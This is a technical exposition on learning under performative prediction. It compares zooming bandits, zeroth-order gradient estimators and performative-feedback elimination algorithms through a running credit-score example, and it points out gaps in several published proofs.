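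The guarantee has to hold for every curve that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and little improvement is possible on the worst one. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, call the grid's rate essentially optimal for one parameter and present an algorithm that does better on easier curves.

### Zooming in on the good models

A fixed grid spends as many models on hopeless regions as on promising ones. The **zooming algorithm** of Kleinberg and colleagues starts with few models and adds more only where the results are good. It keeps a list of active models, each with a measured average loss and a confidence radius r. After n observations the radius is about √(2 log T / n), which is large enough that the measured loss is almost certainly within r of the true risk. Each round has four steps:

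1. Draw a ball around every active model, with radius r/L. Inside that ball, the risk differs from the active model's risk by at most r.
2. If some model lies outside every ball, make it active.
3. For each active model, subtract 2r from the measured loss. One r allows for noise and the other for better models elsewhere in the ball.
4. Deploy the model for which the result is lowest, and update its average and radius.

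Suppose the agency has tried 0.5 on enough borrowers to bring r down to 0.1. The ball then runs from 0.42 to 0.58, and the agency treats 0.5 as representing every score in it. After four times as many borrowers, r is 0.05 and the ball runs from 0.46 to 0.54, so the agency can add new scores on either side.

The deployer stops trying bad models before their balls become small. Let y be an active model whose ball contains the optimum. Its risk is at most r(y) above the optimal risk, and its measured loss is at most another r(y) above that. Its index, the measured loss minus 2r(y), is therefore no higher than the optimal risk. The model x that the deployer picks has an index at least as low, and that index is at least PR(x) − 3r(x), so the excess risk of x is at most 3r(x). So the agency stops trying a score of 0, which has an excess risk of 0.09, once its radius falls below 0.03. Its ball still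 extends 0.024 to the right at that point, so the agency never tries a score of 0.01, while the balls near 0.6 keep shrinking.

How much this saves depends on how many clearly different models are nearly optimal. Take all models whose excess risk is between r and 2r, and count how many can be chosen with no two closer than about r/L. The **zooming dimension** is the smallest d for which this number is at most a constant times (1/r)ᵈ for every r. (Jagadeesan and colleagues use a more technical version with wider bands and covers at several scales, which measures the same thing.)

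In the score example, an excess of at most r means a score within 2√r of 0.6. That interval holds about 1/√r scores at spacing r, so the zooming dimension is one half. A bowl-shaped risk with d parameters has zooming dimension d/2 for the same reason. In the cutoff example, the curve has a sharp corner at its minimum, so the near-optimal interval has a width of order r and the zooming dimension is 0. If the risk is flat over a large region, the zooming dimension can be as high as the number of parameters.

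The regret bound comes from adding up the regret in each band. A band at excess r contains about r⁻ᵈ active models. Each receives at most about (log T)/r² trials, and each trial adds at most 2r to the regret, so the band contributes about r^(−d−1) log T. The bands nearest the optimum contribute most, but models with excess below some r₀ contribute at most r₀T in total, however many there are. Choosing r₀ to balance this against the total from the other bands again gives T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is now the zooming dimension instead of the number of parameters. The deployer doesn't need to know the zooming dimension in advance, but it does need to know L. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) is the definitive version of this work and replaces the 2008 technical report.

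The exponent worsens quickly with dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is T^(−1/(d+2)):

| Zooming dimension d | Regret grows as | Factor in deployments to halve the average | Deployments for an average of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | T^0.600 | 5.7 | about 300 |
| 1 | T^0.667 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 2 | T^0.750 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 5 | T^0.857 | 128 | 10 million |
| 17 | T^0.947 | 524,288 | 10¹⁹ |

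At one deployment a week, 10,000 deployments take 192 years. The last row has the same number of parameters as a credit-scoring simulation by Lee and Zrnic, which is a small model by current standards. If that model's risk were shaped like a perfect bowl, the zooming dimension would be 8.5, and the last row would still require about 30 billion deployments. Having more people per deployment helps only a little, because m₀ enters the bound as m₀^(−1/(d+2)). With d = 17, ten times as many people lower the bound by about 11%.

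Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, give this exponential growth as their reason for not searching for the global optimum. Zooming is subject to it because it uses almost no assumptions about the shape of the risk. If the risk is convex, the deployer can instead move repeatedly in directions that lower it.

### Estimating the slope by deploying perturbed models

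Gradient descent requires the gradient of the performative risk, which the deployer can't calculate without knowing how the population responds. The deployer can estimate the gradient by deploying models slightly to either side of the current one and comparing their measured losses. Methods that use only function values are called *zeroth-order* or derivative-free.

One deployment per step is enough, as Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed. With a single parameter, toss a coin and deploy either θ + δ or θ − δ. If the observed loss is ℓ, record +ℓ/δ in the first case and −ℓ/δ in the second. A single record says almost nothing about the slope, but the average over both outcomes is

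[PR(θ + δ) − PR(θ − δ)] / 2δ,

which is close to the slope when δ is small. With d parameters, the deployer draws a random direction u of length 1, deploys θ + δu, and uses

g = (d/δ) · ℓ(z; θ + δu) · u.

The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of any vector's squared length. The average of g is the gradient of a slightly blurred risk, whose value at each point is the mean of the original risk over a ball of radius δ centered there.

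The difficulty is the size of g. If losses are around 1, g has a length of about d/δ even where the true gradient is zero. For gradient steps of size η on a convex risk, the standard analysis bounds the regret by a sum of three terms, which up to constants are

1/η + ηT(d/δ)² + δLT.

The first term comes from starting away from the best θ, the second from noisy steps, and the third from blurring the loss and deploying θ + δu instead of θ. The best η makes the first two terms about d√T/δ. The best δ is then proportional to √d·T^(−1/4), and the total grows as √d·T^(3/4).

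With two deployments per step, the deployer can use a difference instead:

g = (d/2δ) · [PR(θ + δu) − PR(θ − δu)] · u.

Suppose for now that the deployer knows both risks exactly. They differ by at most 2δL, so g is never longer than dL, however small δ is. The deployer can therefore make δ so small that the third term hardly matters, and balancing the first two gives d√T.

Lee and Zrnic prove both rates for performative prediction. Their theorems also allow the optimum to move, at an extra cost, but with a fixed optimum the bounds reduce to these:

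| Method | What the deployer measures | Convex risk | Strongly convex risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment per step | One person's loss | √d · T^(3/4) | d^(2/3) · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3) |
| Two deployments per step | Both risks exactly | d√T | d² log T |

Unlike zooming's exponent, the exponent in the one-deployment rate for convex risk does not depend on the number of parameters. It is 0.75, the same as zooming's when the zooming dimension is 2 and lower than zooming's when that dimension is higher. With 17 parameters, zooming's exponent can be as high as 0.947. The one-deployment rate requires performative risk to be convex, which it often isn't, even when the loss is.

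### Why a second deployment helps less with real people

The two-deployment rate depends on knowing both risks exactly. Lee and Zrnic suggest imagining that the method splits the population in half and gives each half a different model. If the halves are very large, their average losses are close to the true risks. With small samples they aren't close, and Lee and Zrnic say the method is then inappropriate because nobody can receive both models.

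In the score example, the true slope at θ = 0.5 is −0.05. Suppose the agency gives one borrower a score of 0.51 and another a score of 0.49, subtracts the second loss from the first, and divides by 0.02. The true risks are 0.412025 and 0.413025, so the estimate equals the true slope on average. But each borrower's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the errors are independent, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.35. Dividing by 0.02 increases the standard deviation to 17.5, which is 350 times the size of the slope. The agency would need about 122,000 borrowers under each score to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the slope.

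A smaller δ makes this worse. Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi (2026), in *Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking*, bound the noise variance by σ²/(2δ²n), where σ² is the variance of one person's loss and n is the number of people per model. They also say this variance arises because the two deployments draw from different distributions and cannot share their randomness.

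An agency that knows its loss function might try to reduce this noise by using one borrower's record for both calculations. Most of the noise then cancels, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.5, but the average also changes, from −0.05 to +0.075. Reusing the record holds the population's response fixed, so the calculation measures only how well different scores fit the existing data. An agency that followed it would lower its score from 0.5 to 0.4, the stable score, instead of raising it to 0.6. Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, found the same bias in general. In their simulation with a quartic risk curve, the method that reused samples settled at a point where the true slope was not zero.

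Liu and colleagues also analysed the version that draws a fresh sample for each model. Its average is correct, but they proved that its mean squared length is at least of order d²/δ², the same order as the one-deployment estimate's. In their simulation it did reach a point of zero slope, but it used twice as many samples per update.

Using a second deployment still roughly halves the error. In the score example with δ = 0.01, a one-deployment estimate has a standard deviation of about 48. Averaging two of them, so that both methods use two borrowers, lowers this to 34, compared with 17.5 for the two-deployment difference. The improvement is useful, but it is the same factor at every small δ, so it does not change the rate.

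Similar losses of efficiency occur when the risk isn't convex and the deployer looks only for a model where the gradient has length at most τ. When both queries can share their randomness, the number of observations grows as d/τ⁴. Hikima and Takeda compared methods for populations that react to the model, and their best bounds were of order d²/τ⁶, or d²/τ⁵ if the curvature also changes smoothly. Halving τ therefore requires 64 or 32 times as many observations, instead of 16. They improved on earlier bounds, some of which grew as d⁴, by averaging over several random directions before each step.

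Chayti and colleagues reach the same rates with one direction per step. Their method keeps a running estimate of the part of the gradient that comes from the population's response, and uses each new pair of deployments only to correct it. As the estimate improves, the choice of direction adds less noise. The sampling noise remains, so the rate in τ stays the same. They also show that by serving more people each time, a deployer can collect the same total number of observations in fewer deployments, of order d²/τ² instead of d²/τ⁶. None of these results bounds regret, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee that a model is close to the best one.

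### A gap in the √(dN) bound

Chen and colleagues state a much better result in their Lemma 1. Their Algorithm 3 deploys two models per step and shows each to one new person. If the performative risk is convex and Lipschitz, the lemma gives this algorithm a regret of order √(dN) over N people, up to a factor for the probability of failure. The noise described above should rule out such a rate for a method of this kind, so the proof needs careful checking.

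The proof relies on the claim that the squared length of the gradient estimate is at most a constant times dL². Chen and colleagues support this claim by citing a lemma from Shamir (2015), *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*. That lemma covers a setting in which an opponent picks one function fₜ in each round, and the learner sees the value of that same function at both points. The function must be Lipschitz. On a small sphere of radius δ, a Lipschitz function typically differs from its average by about δ/√d. The squared length of the estimate scales as the square of this deviation times d²/δ², so δ cancels and a factor of d is left.

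Two different people give two different functions. One person may repay and the other default, and the gap between their losses doesn't shrink as δ does. Shamir's proof doesn't control that gap, so the lemma doesn't cover fresh samples at each point. The noise therefore breaks the bound, although Chen and colleagues describe Algorithm 3 as a straightforward extension of an earlier method from exact to noisy evaluations.

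The score example confirms this. Algorithm 3 sets δ = √(d/T), so with one parameter and 10,000 steps, δ is 0.01. The mean squared estimate at θ = 0.5 is then about 306. The claim would require it to be at most a constant times 0.09, since the risk curve is never steeper than 0.3. No constant works for every T, because the mean squared estimate grows in proportion to T while the supposed bound stays fixed.

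Even observing the same person under both models might not satisfy Shamir's conditions. Suppose each borrower has a fixed threshold and repays if the score is above it. Raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the outcome for one borrower in 200. The estimated slope is −25 for that borrower and 0.5 or −0.5 for everyone else. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 1.8, about a tenth of 17.5. The standard deviation still grows without limit as δ shrinks, because an individual outcome that jumps from default to repayment is not Lipschitz in the score.

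The error affects the algorithm as well as the proof. Algorithm 3 uses a step size of 1/√(dT), and multiplying this by the factor d/2δ in the gradient estimate gives exactly one half for any T and d. Each step's length is therefore half the difference between two people's losses, and a longer run doesn't make the steps smaller.

In the score example, the agency raises its score by about half when only the borrower with the slightly higher score repays, and cuts it by about half when only the other borrower repays. Otherwise the score barely moves. Rises and cuts are almost equally likely, but one of each multiplies the score by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so over many rounds the score shrinks towards 0. The true slope pushes it back up by at most 0.3/√T per step, which matters only when the score is already close to 0. As T grows, the average excess risk therefore approaches 0.09, the worst in the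 range, and total regret is linear.

Serving more people per deployment restores the gradient bound, but not the stated rate. The noise in the squared estimate falls as 1/n, so n has to grow in proportion to T. With 10,000 steps, the agency would need about 3,400 borrowers under each score, or 68 million in all, to bring the noise down to 0.09. Regret over deployments is then of order √(dT), as in the exact case. But N is now of order T², and each deployment's regret applies to about T people, so regret over people is of order √d·T^(3/2), or √d·N^(3/4). This is the same rate as for one deployment per step with one person each.

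Published work supports the diagnosis but does not apply it to Lemma 1. Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound for fresh samples that covers estimates of this kind, though their argument is about the estimator in general. Lee and Zrnic mention Chen and colleagues' two-deployment method as similar to their own but do not discuss its rate. Hikima and Takeda list the main bound from Chen and colleagues' paper, which grows as N^(5/6), without correction. The proof of that bound reuses the faulty gradient claim, so it has the same gap.

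### Comparing models that are far apart

Regret of order √N is still possible with noisy losses and a convex risk, but it takes a method that doesn't divide small differences in loss by a small δ. *Stochastic convex optimization with bandit feedback* (Agarwal, Foster and colleagues, 2011) compares models that are far apart and uses convexity to discard whole regions.

With one parameter, the deployer tries the points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along the current interval. In the score example these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with risks of 0.441, 0.4125 and 0.416. Once the agency is confident that 0.25 is worse than 0.5, it can discard every score below 0.25, because a convex curve that falls from 0.25 to 0.5 must be even higher to the left of 0.25. With about 400 borrowers under each score, the difference in risk is twice its standard error. Estimating the slope at 0.5 with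 δ = 0.01 took 122,000 borrowers per score just to reduce the error to the size of the slope.

If the two outer points have similar losses, comparing them doesn't show which side to discard. But if the centre point's loss is clearly lower than both, the deployer can drop the outer quarter on each side. If all three losses are too close to tell apart, the deployer keeps sampling them. Regret stays low even during this search, because a convex curve that is nearly level across three well-spaced points can't drop far below them anywhere in the interval.

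With more parameters, the intervals become regions of a d-dimensional space. The method then combines the centre-point test with the ellipsoid algorithm, which repeatedly cuts away part of a region and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Agarwal and colleagues note that the older zeroth-order method they build on does not by itself bring the average regret to zero. Their combination has regret of order √T, but multiplied by a high power of d.

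*A simple and improved algorithm for noisy, convex, zeroth-order optimisation* (2024) presents a method that its author expects to extend easily to a total regret of order d²√n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of noisy evaluations. At each stage the method has to approximate the centre of mass of a convex region, which usually takes a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues estimate that, to bring just the final model within Δ of the optimal risk, zeroth-order methods in general need about d²/Δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors. With 17 parameters, d² is 289, so a gap of 0.01 requires about 2.9 million people, each of whom supplies a single number.

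## Using samples to judge models never deployed

The deployer has full records for each group of people, while bandit feedback would give it only their average loss. Because it also knows the loss function, it can calculate how any other model would have done on the same people. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this information **performative feedback**, and their main algorithm uses it to rule out bad models without deploying them.

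Suppose the agency in the score example publishes 0.5 and sees 42.5% of borrowers repay. A bandit algorithm would record only the loss, 0.4125. But the agency can put any other score θ′ into the formula ½ + ½θ′² − 0.425θ′ and get that score's loss on these borrowers. For a score of 1, the loss is 0.575, which is the decoupled risk DPR(0.5, 1). The only thing the agency still doesn't know about this score is how many borrowers would have repaid if it had published 1.

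Performative feedback therefore provides less than full information. Jagadeesan and colleagues contrast it with work on security games in which the defender learns the attacker's type after each round and already knows how every type responds. That defender can calculate the exact loss of any strategy, while the agency doesn't know in advance how its borrowers will respond.

### Bounding the risk of an untried model

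The error from judging θ′ on data that θ produced is

PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z′; θ′)] − E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z′ drawn from D(θ′) and z from D(θ).

Both terms use the same model, so only the data differ. The Lipschitz argument in the previous section already bounded this difference, as the second of its two brackets:

|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ εL_z‖θ − θ′‖.

That argument needed a second allowance, L_θ‖θ − θ′‖, for the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed. The deployer can now calculate that effect, so the allowance is no longer needed.

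Each deployed model gives its own upper and lower bound on PR(θ′), and the deployer keeps the tightest of each:

max over deployed θ of [DPR(θ, θ′) − εL_z‖θ − θ′‖] ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ min over deployed θ of [DPR(θ, θ′) + εL_z‖θ − θ′‖].

These are the **performative confidence bounds**. (Kehrenberg and colleagues print the upper bound with the two models swapped inside the loss. That version is false, because without any feedback it would imply that every model is at least as good as every other.)

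In the score example, ε is 0.25 and L_z is 1. If the agency knows the distribution under 0.5 exactly, it gets these bounds:

| Score | Loss on the data from 0.5 | Performative bounds | Lipschitz bounds, L = 1.25 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.418 | 0.368 to 0.468 | 0.163 to 0.663 | 0.433 |
| 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.400 to 0.450 | 0.288 to 0.538 | 0.410 |
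| 1 | 0.575 | 0.450 to 0.700 | 0 to 1 | 0.450 |

The Lipschitz bounds are centred on 0.4125 at every score and widen by 1.25 per unit of distance, so at scores of 0 and 1 they are too wide to rule out any loss between 0 and 1. The performative bounds are centred on the known loss at each score and widen by 0.25 per unit.

### Ruling out scores

A model can't be optimal if the lower bound on its risk is above the upper bound on another model's risk. Jagadeesan and colleagues write PR_LB(θ) for the lower bound on the risk of model θ and PR_min for the smallest upper bound over all models. The excess risk of θ is at least PR_LB(θ) − PR_min, so the deployer can discard θ whenever this difference is positive.

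After the agency deploys 0.5, PR_min is 0.4125. For scores above 0.5, the lower bound is

½ + ½θ′² − 0.425θ′ − 0.25(θ′ − 0.5),

which exceeds 0.4125 once θ′ is above 0.85. One deployment therefore rules out every score from 0.85 to 1, although no borrower has received a score in that range. It rules out nothing at the low end. If the agency then deploys 0, it sees 30% of borrowers repay, and the lower bound from those data is ½ + ½θ′² − 0.55θ′. This exceeds 0.4125 for scores below 0.193.

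| What the agency uses | Ruled out by deploying 0.5 | Ruled out after also deploying 0 | Share of scores left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative bounds | above 0.85 | below 0.193 and above 0.85 | 66% |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 1.25 | nothing | below 0.07 | 93% |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 0.3 | nothing | below 0.292 | 71% |

The last row is for a hypothetical agency that knows the true steepness of its risk curve, which is never more than 0.3. That agency does much better than one using 1.25, and at the low end it also does better than the performative bounds. So part of the performative bounds' advantage over the usual Lipschitz bound comes from 1.25 being a loose constant.

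The agency could also tighten the performative bounds using only the loss function, which it already knows. The constant L_z = 1 covers the worst score, but the loss of a particular score θ′ changes by only θ′ when a borrower switches between default and repayment. With an allowance of 0.25θ′|θ′ − 0.5|, deploying 0.5 alone would rule out every score below 0.233 or above 0.7.

Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if every model is within γ of a deployed one, the deployer can estimate every model's risk to within γεL_z from the nearest deployed model's data. An agency that deploys 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 can estimate every risk to within 0.025. If it kept only the average losses and used each one as the estimate for neighbouring scores, its guarantee would be 0.125. The two methods' largest actual errors are much closer to each other, at 0.025 and 0.0275, because the risk changes slowly from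 score to score in this example.

Performative feedback helps more when the loss depends strongly on the model but people hardly react to the model. If the feedback coefficient were 0.025 instead of 0.25, the largest error on this grid would be 0.0025 with the full records and about 0.06 with only the average losses.

The performative bounds also allow the loss to jump as the model changes. Suppose the agency pays a fee of 0.02 per borrower whenever its score is above 0.55. The risk curve then has a jump, so it isn't Lipschitz for any constant. But the performative bounds still work, because the agency knows the fee for every score and the fee doesn't change the gap between PR(θ′) and DPR(θ, θ′).

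In the cutoff example, the population's response jumps, so ε is infinite and data from one side of the cutoff give no information about risk on the other. A bandit algorithm that ignores the records can still find the optimum there, although it doesn't cover every case that the sample-based approach does.

### Eliminating models in phases

With real samples, the deployer has only an estimate of DPR(θ, θ′). The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues handles this by working in phases, each more precise than the last. It begins with every model *active*, meaning still a candidate for the optimum. Phase p, counting from 0, goes as follows:

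1. Set the tolerance γ_p to 2⁻ᵖ and the radius r_p to γ_p/(εL_z). Over a distance r_p, the population's response can change a model's risk by at most γ_p.
2. Choose a *net*, the smallest set of models such that every active model is within r_p of one of them.
3. Pick a model from the net at random and keep it deployed for n_p rounds, where n_p is (2C + 3√log T)²/(γ_p²m₀), rounded up. Here m₀ is the number of people per round and C measures the complexity of the loss, explained below.
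4. Use the data from this phase to recalculate PR_min and the lower bound of every active model. Discard each active model whose lower bound is above PR_min + 2γ_p.
5. Remove a model from the net if no active model remains within r_p of it. Return to step 3 until the net is empty, then start the next phase.

The extra 2γ_p in step 4 allows for sampling error in both bounds. The tolerance halves in each phase, so each deployment must last four times as long as in the previous phase.

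Jagadeesan and colleagues considered adapting the zooming algorithm from the previous section instead. Zooming lets a tried model represent every model within a certain distance, which fails when the loss can jump. A natural repair is to measure distance by how much better θ′ might be than θ, given the data from θ:

PR(θ) − DPR(θ, θ′) + εL_z‖θ − θ′‖.

But this quantity depends on the direction. In the score example, it is 0.03 from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.06 from 0.6 to 0.4. The analysis of zooming requires a symmetric distance. The phased algorithm avoids this problem by spreading its deployments evenly over the active models, to learn how the population responds throughout that region, and by using the losses only to discard models.

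### The regret bound

Theorem 3 of Jagadeesan and colleagues states that after T rounds the algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · [(εL_z)ᵈB²/m₀]^(1/(d+2)) + B√(T/m₀),

where B = √log T + C and d is a version of the zooming dimension. The theorem requires no convexity and lets the loss depend on θ in almost any way.

The choice of n_p ensures that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T², every estimate of DPR(θ, θ′) in phase p is within γ_p of the true value, for every deployed θ and every θ′. When this holds, the algorithm never discards the optimum. The optimum's estimated lower bound is at most γ_p above its true risk, and PR_min is at most γ_p below that risk, so the lower bound exceeds PR_min by at most 2γ_p.

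Every model still active at the end of phase p is within r_p of a deployed model, because step 5 removes a model from the net only when no active model is left near it. A surviving model's excess risk over the optimum is at most 8γ_p, made up of four allowances of γ_p for the population's response and four for sampling error, including the 2γ_p in the elimination rule. A model deployed in phase p survived the previous phase, so its excess risk is at most 16γ_p.

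The two terms of the theorem come from early and late phases. The theorem assumes that all parameters lie within distance 1 of the origin, so while r_p is at least 1, a single model is close enough to all the others to serve as the whole net. That model stays deployed for about B²/(γ_p²m₀) rounds and adds at most 16γ_p to the regret per round, so the phase adds on the order of B²/(γ_pm₀). After stopping at tolerance γ, the remaining rounds add at most about γT. Choosing γ to balance these two amounts gives B√(T/m₀), the second term.

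In later phases the net contains more models, about r_p⁻ᵈ. The first term comes from multiplying the regret from each deployment by this number and balancing the total against the regret of the remaining rounds. Its exponent of T has the same form as in the bound for zooming, but εL_z replaces L_θ + εL_z.

In the score example, the constant drops from 1.25 to 0.25. If d is one half for both methods, this drop multiplies the leading term by about 0.72. However, B² also replaces log T in that term, which raises the term by about 26% when T = 10,000 and C = 1. The net improvement is 9%, before counting the second term or the constants that both theorems leave out. The improvement is larger when the loss is steep and feedback is weak, but for any positive ε the exponent is still (d + 1)/(d + 2), so the number of deployments grows just as rapidly as d rises.

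### The price of judging every model at once

A single sample has to give accurate losses for all models, and with many models some will look good by chance. The **Rademacher complexity** measures this risk. It is defined by giving each of n people a random sign, plus or minus, and choosing the model whose losses best match those signs. Because the signs are random, only a rich class of models can match them closely. Jagadeesan and colleagues multiply the average signed loss of the best-matching model by √n, and let C be any upper bound on the result that holds for every sample size and every deployed model.

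For the score example, C = 1 is large enough. The agency estimates only the repayment rate of a group of borrowers, and an error in that rate changes the estimated loss of any score by at most the size of the error. Richer models need a larger C, so each one has to stay deployed longer. With T = 10,000 and one person per round, raising C from 1 to 10 makes each deployment almost seven times as long.

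Jagadeesan and colleagues note that C is polynomial in the number of parameters for many natural classes, but that the ordinary Lipschitz bandit bound may be better when C is very large. The zooming bound does not depend on C, because zooming requires only the loss of the deployed model. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest an algorithm that would keep both sets of bounds and use the tighter one at each point, but they leave it to future work.

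### When the population stops reacting

If ε is zero, the data never change, so one sufficiently large sample is enough to evaluate every model. In the score example without feedback, 30% of borrowers repay regardless of the score the agency publishes, so the best score is 0.3. An agency with only bandit feedback would still have to try many scores to find this out, while one that uses its records can learn it whichever score it publishes.

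The theorem reflects this difference. As ε goes to zero, the first term vanishes if d is positive, and the regret grows as √T. (If d is zero, the first term doesn't depend on ε, but it is the same size as the second.) The agency could do better than √T in this case by refitting to all past data, which would keep its regret logarithmic because its loss is strongly convex and nothing it does affects the data. The theorem also covers losses that are much less well-behaved.

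Comparing the two terms also shows how weak feedback has to be before it stops mattering. When d is positive, the first term is smaller than the second, up to constants, only if

εL_z < B/√(Tm₀).

With one borrower per round, this threshold is about 0.04 for 10,000 rounds and 0.005 for a million. The deployer needs to learn about smaller reactions when it plans to run more rounds or has more borrowers per round.

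### Eliminations within a phase

The net is fixed at the start of a phase, but early deployments often make later ones unnecessary. Jagadeesan and colleagues account for this with the **sequential zooming dimension**. The ordinary zooming dimension counts every model in the net at each level of excess risk. The sequential version puts the net in random order and counts only the models that earlier deployments don't rule out, averaged over the possible orders, so it is never larger.

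Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example with three models, each half a unit from the other two, whose risks are 0, 1/8 and 15/64. Every other model has a risk of 1. The data never change, but the deployer doesn't know this and allows for εL_z = 1/32. A fine enough net contains all three models, two of which are suboptimal. The researchers show that the algorithm deploys at most 1.5 suboptimal models on average, and that the sequential dimension is at most 0.23, while the ordinary dimension is at least 0.39.

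The saving is larger than that. Deploying any of the three models reveals the risks of the other two to within 1/64. This is precise enough to rule out either of them if it is suboptimal, so the algorithm never deploys more than one bad model. However, the dimensions of 0.23 and 0.39 depend on setting a free constant in the definition to 1. With a constant of 2, both are zero. The example therefore shows that fewer deployments are needed, but not that the exponent is better.

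The proof that the theorem holds with the sequential dimension also has a gap. It treats a model as ruled out if any earlier model in the random order could have ruled it out, including models that the algorithm skipped. Suppose A's data rule out B but not C, and B's data would have ruled out C. After deploying A, the algorithm skips B, never collects B's data, and may have to deploy C, which the proof leaves out of its count. The argument is complete for the ordinary zooming dimension.

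### How long the phases take

The two exact deployments above ruled out a third of the scores, but the algorithm takes far longer to rule out any. Suppose the agency has 10,000 rounds with one borrower each, and sets C to 1:

| Phase | Tolerance | Radius | Models in the net | Rounds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 124 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 494 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1,973 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 7,892 |

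The first three phases take about 2,590 rounds. They can't eliminate any scores, whatever the borrowers do, because two scores' losses on the same data never differ by more than 0.5, and the elimination rule requires a difference of more than 2, 1 and 0.5 in the three phases respectively. The next phase, phase 3, needs 7,892 rounds, but only about 7,410 remain, so the horizon ends before the agency can discard any scores.

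The agency's regret may still be low, but for an unrelated reason. In phase 3, the only score within 0.5 of all the others is 0.5, which happens to be close to the optimum. Any score would do in the earlier phases. If the agency used 0.5 there too, its total regret would be 25, but if it used 0, the total would be about 250. An agency that stayed at the stable score of 0.4 would have a regret of 100.

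The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale. With the constants from the proof, the second term alone is more than 30,000, although regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000. The formula for n_p is also very conservative. By the end of phase 3, the tolerance of 0.125 would be about 22 times the standard error of the repayment rate. A bound designed for this example, which needs to estimate only that one rate, would allow deployments almost nine times shorter. Those would still be too long, because even with perfectly accurate estimates the rule would not discard any score before phase 6, where the tolerance is about 0.016, and the shorter deployments would reach that phase only after about 66,000 rounds.

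More people per round shorten each deployment in proportion, until it lasts a single round:

| Borrowers per round | Rounds before phase 6 starts | Rounds per model in phase 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,790 | 5,051 |
| 1,000 | 584 | 506 |

With 100 borrowers per round, the 10,000 rounds run out during the first deployment of phase 6. With 1,000 per round, the agency finishes that phase by round 4,632 at the latest. By then it has used data from several million borrowers to rule out scores below about 0.21 and above about 0.96.

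Theorem 3 doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes that m₀ is small compared with B², which is about 16 here. The proof needs this assumption only to control the effect of rounding n_p up to a whole round. The guarantees that the optimum stays active and that survivors are within 8γ_p of it hold for any m₀. However, 8γ_p is 0.125 in phase 6, and no score in the example has an excess risk above 0.09, so the second guarantee rules out no scores until phase 7.

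### What the deployer has to know and do

The algorithm takes εL_z as an input. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that ε is generally unknown, and they suggest adapting bandit methods that don't need the Lipschitz constant. A value that is too high only slows the search, but one that is too low can eliminate the optimum. Suppose the agency believes ε is 0.05 when it is actually 0.25, and deploys the stable score, 0.4. On the resulting data, a score of 0.6 has a loss of 0.44. The agency allows only 0.01 for the borrowers' response, so it concludes that a score of 0.6 has a risk of at least 0.43 and discards it because the deployed score has a risk of 0.42. It keeps only scores between 0.3 and 0.5. With the correct ε, the allowance would be 0.05 and the agency would keep 0.6 as a candidate.

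The condition is somewhat flexible, because the proof needs only that DPR(θ, θ′) changes by a limited amount as the deployed model θ changes. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a bounded loss is enough for this if the deployer can limit the data shift in total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves but not how far.

Computation is another obstacle, though Jagadeesan and colleagues don't discuss it. After every deployment, the algorithm has to minimise an upper bound over all models and update the lower bound of every active model. It then has to find a smallest net for the remaining region, which may have an irregular shape. With one parameter, the agency can do all this on a fine grid. With 17 parameters, a grid of just ten values for each has 10¹⁷ points. The theorem permits losses with many local minima, so the agency can't in general use convex optimisation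 instead. The theorem limits the number of deployments but not the computing time between them.

The algorithm also sometimes deploys a model after establishing that it isn't optimal. Step 5 keeps a model in the net as long as any active model is within r_p of it, because data from deploying it would help to judge the active one. Suppose the agency has ruled out scores below 0.193 and its net includes 0.15, which covers scores from 0.05 to 0.25. The agency still publishes 0.15, with an excess risk of about 0.05, to learn about scores between 0.193 and 0.25. Jagadeesan and colleagues find it attractive for the people affected that the algorithm can discard bad regions without deploying anything there, but they also call for explicit limits on which models a deployer may try.

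Later surveys still present this as the method to use when little is known about how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it can't go wrong by assuming a false model of the population, but it learns so slowly that an approximate model may do better when data are scarce. Lee and Zrnic wrote in 2026 that sensitivity conditions like the one used here are still fairly restrictive, and that relaxing them is an open question. Regret can grow more slowly under stronger assumptions. For location families, where the model shifts the data by an unknown linear function, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the risk isn't convex.

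## When the form of the data shift is known

If an agency knows that repayment rises in a straight line with its score, it only needs to learn the line's intercept and slope. Suppose it knows from old records that 30% of borrowers repay at a score of 0, but doesn't know the amount μ by which each unit of score raises this rate. The agency publishes a score of 1, sees 55% repay, and concludes that μ is 0.25. It can now calculate the performative risk of every score, so it can find the optimum, 0.6, with one deployment to a large enough group. Using the performative confidence bounds, which don't assume a straight line, the agency still hadn't ruled out two thirds of the scores after two such deployments.

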